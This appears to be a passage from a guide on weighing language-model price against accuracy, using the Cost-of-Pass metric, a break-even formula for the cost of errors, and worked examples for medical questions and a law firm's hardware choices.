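Asking several models every question and taking a majority vote is much less attractive. In *From Small to Large*, the best committee of four models cost 3.1 times as much as the best single model and scored only 1.1 points higher, even though the researchers picked its members after seeing the results.

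### Choosing a model by the cost of its errors

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and accuracy in one figure, the expected cost of getting a correct answer:

$$v = \frac{C}{R}$$

The expected cost of a correct answer is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. A model that costs one cent per attempt and succeeds half the time therefore costs two cents per correct answer. Where a human expert would be cheaper, Erol and colleagues use the expert's cost instead. On GPQA Diamond, this gave an expected cost of $18.58 per question with Llama 3.1 8B and $10.43 with the 405B version, because the larger model left less work for the expert. Those models are now old, but a model's own price still hardly matters when a person has to answer whatever the model can't.

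The formula assumes that somebody can recognise a wrong answer at no cost and simply try again. When a doctor or lawyer acts on a wrong answer, the damage can cost far more than another attempt. It is better to count errors separately. If a model costs *c* per question and has accuracy *a*, and an average error costs *L*, each question costs

$$c + (1-a)\,L$$

in total. The larger model is worth its price when *L* is greater than the break-even value

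$$L^{*} = \frac{c_{\text{large}} - c_{\text{small}}}{a_{\text{large}} - a_{\text{small}}}$$

At hosted prices, the break-even value of avoiding an error is usually very small. On the medical questions, moving from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 68 cents more and gave about 665 more correct answers, or a tenth of a cent for each error avoided. Moving from there to GPT-5.6 Luna cost another $8.05 and gave 32 more correct answers, or about 25 cents for each error avoided. Almost any medical error costs more than that, so Luna is worth the extra money if its one-point lead is real, but the test was too small to tell whether it is.

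The calculation is closer when an organisation pays for its own hardware. Suppose a law firm can run a small model on a card like Glenn's for $131 a month, or a larger one on a server that costs $3 an hour, which is $2,190 a month. Both can handle the firm's questions. On a test using the firm's documents, the larger model gives three more correct answers per 100. If the firm asks 3,000 questions a month, the extra $2,059 prevents 90 errors, at about $23 each. If it asks 30,000, the same amount prevents 900 errors, at $2.29 each.

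If a typical error takes up ten minutes of a lawyer's time at $120 an hour, it costs $20. At that cost, the small model is slightly better value at 3,000 questions a month, and the larger one is much better value at 30,000. This holds only if the lawyers notice the errors. If one error in 100 goes unnoticed and costs a client $10,000, the average error costs about $120, and the larger model is worth buying at either volume.

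Waiting for a slower model also costs money. In the Uzbek legal test, Gemma took 34 seconds longer per question than Qwen. If a lawyer on $120 an hour waited for each answer, the extra time would cost $1.14 per question. If Gemma gave five more good answers per 100, each error avoided would cost about $23, excluding hardware.

The accuracy gap in these calculations was measured in a test, so it is uncertain too. If the 95% interval for the law firm's three-point gap ran from one point to five, the break-even value at 3,000 questions a month would be between $14 and $69. The firm could buy the server with some confidence if an error cost it $120, which is above that range. At $20, which is within the range, it should test the models on more questions first.
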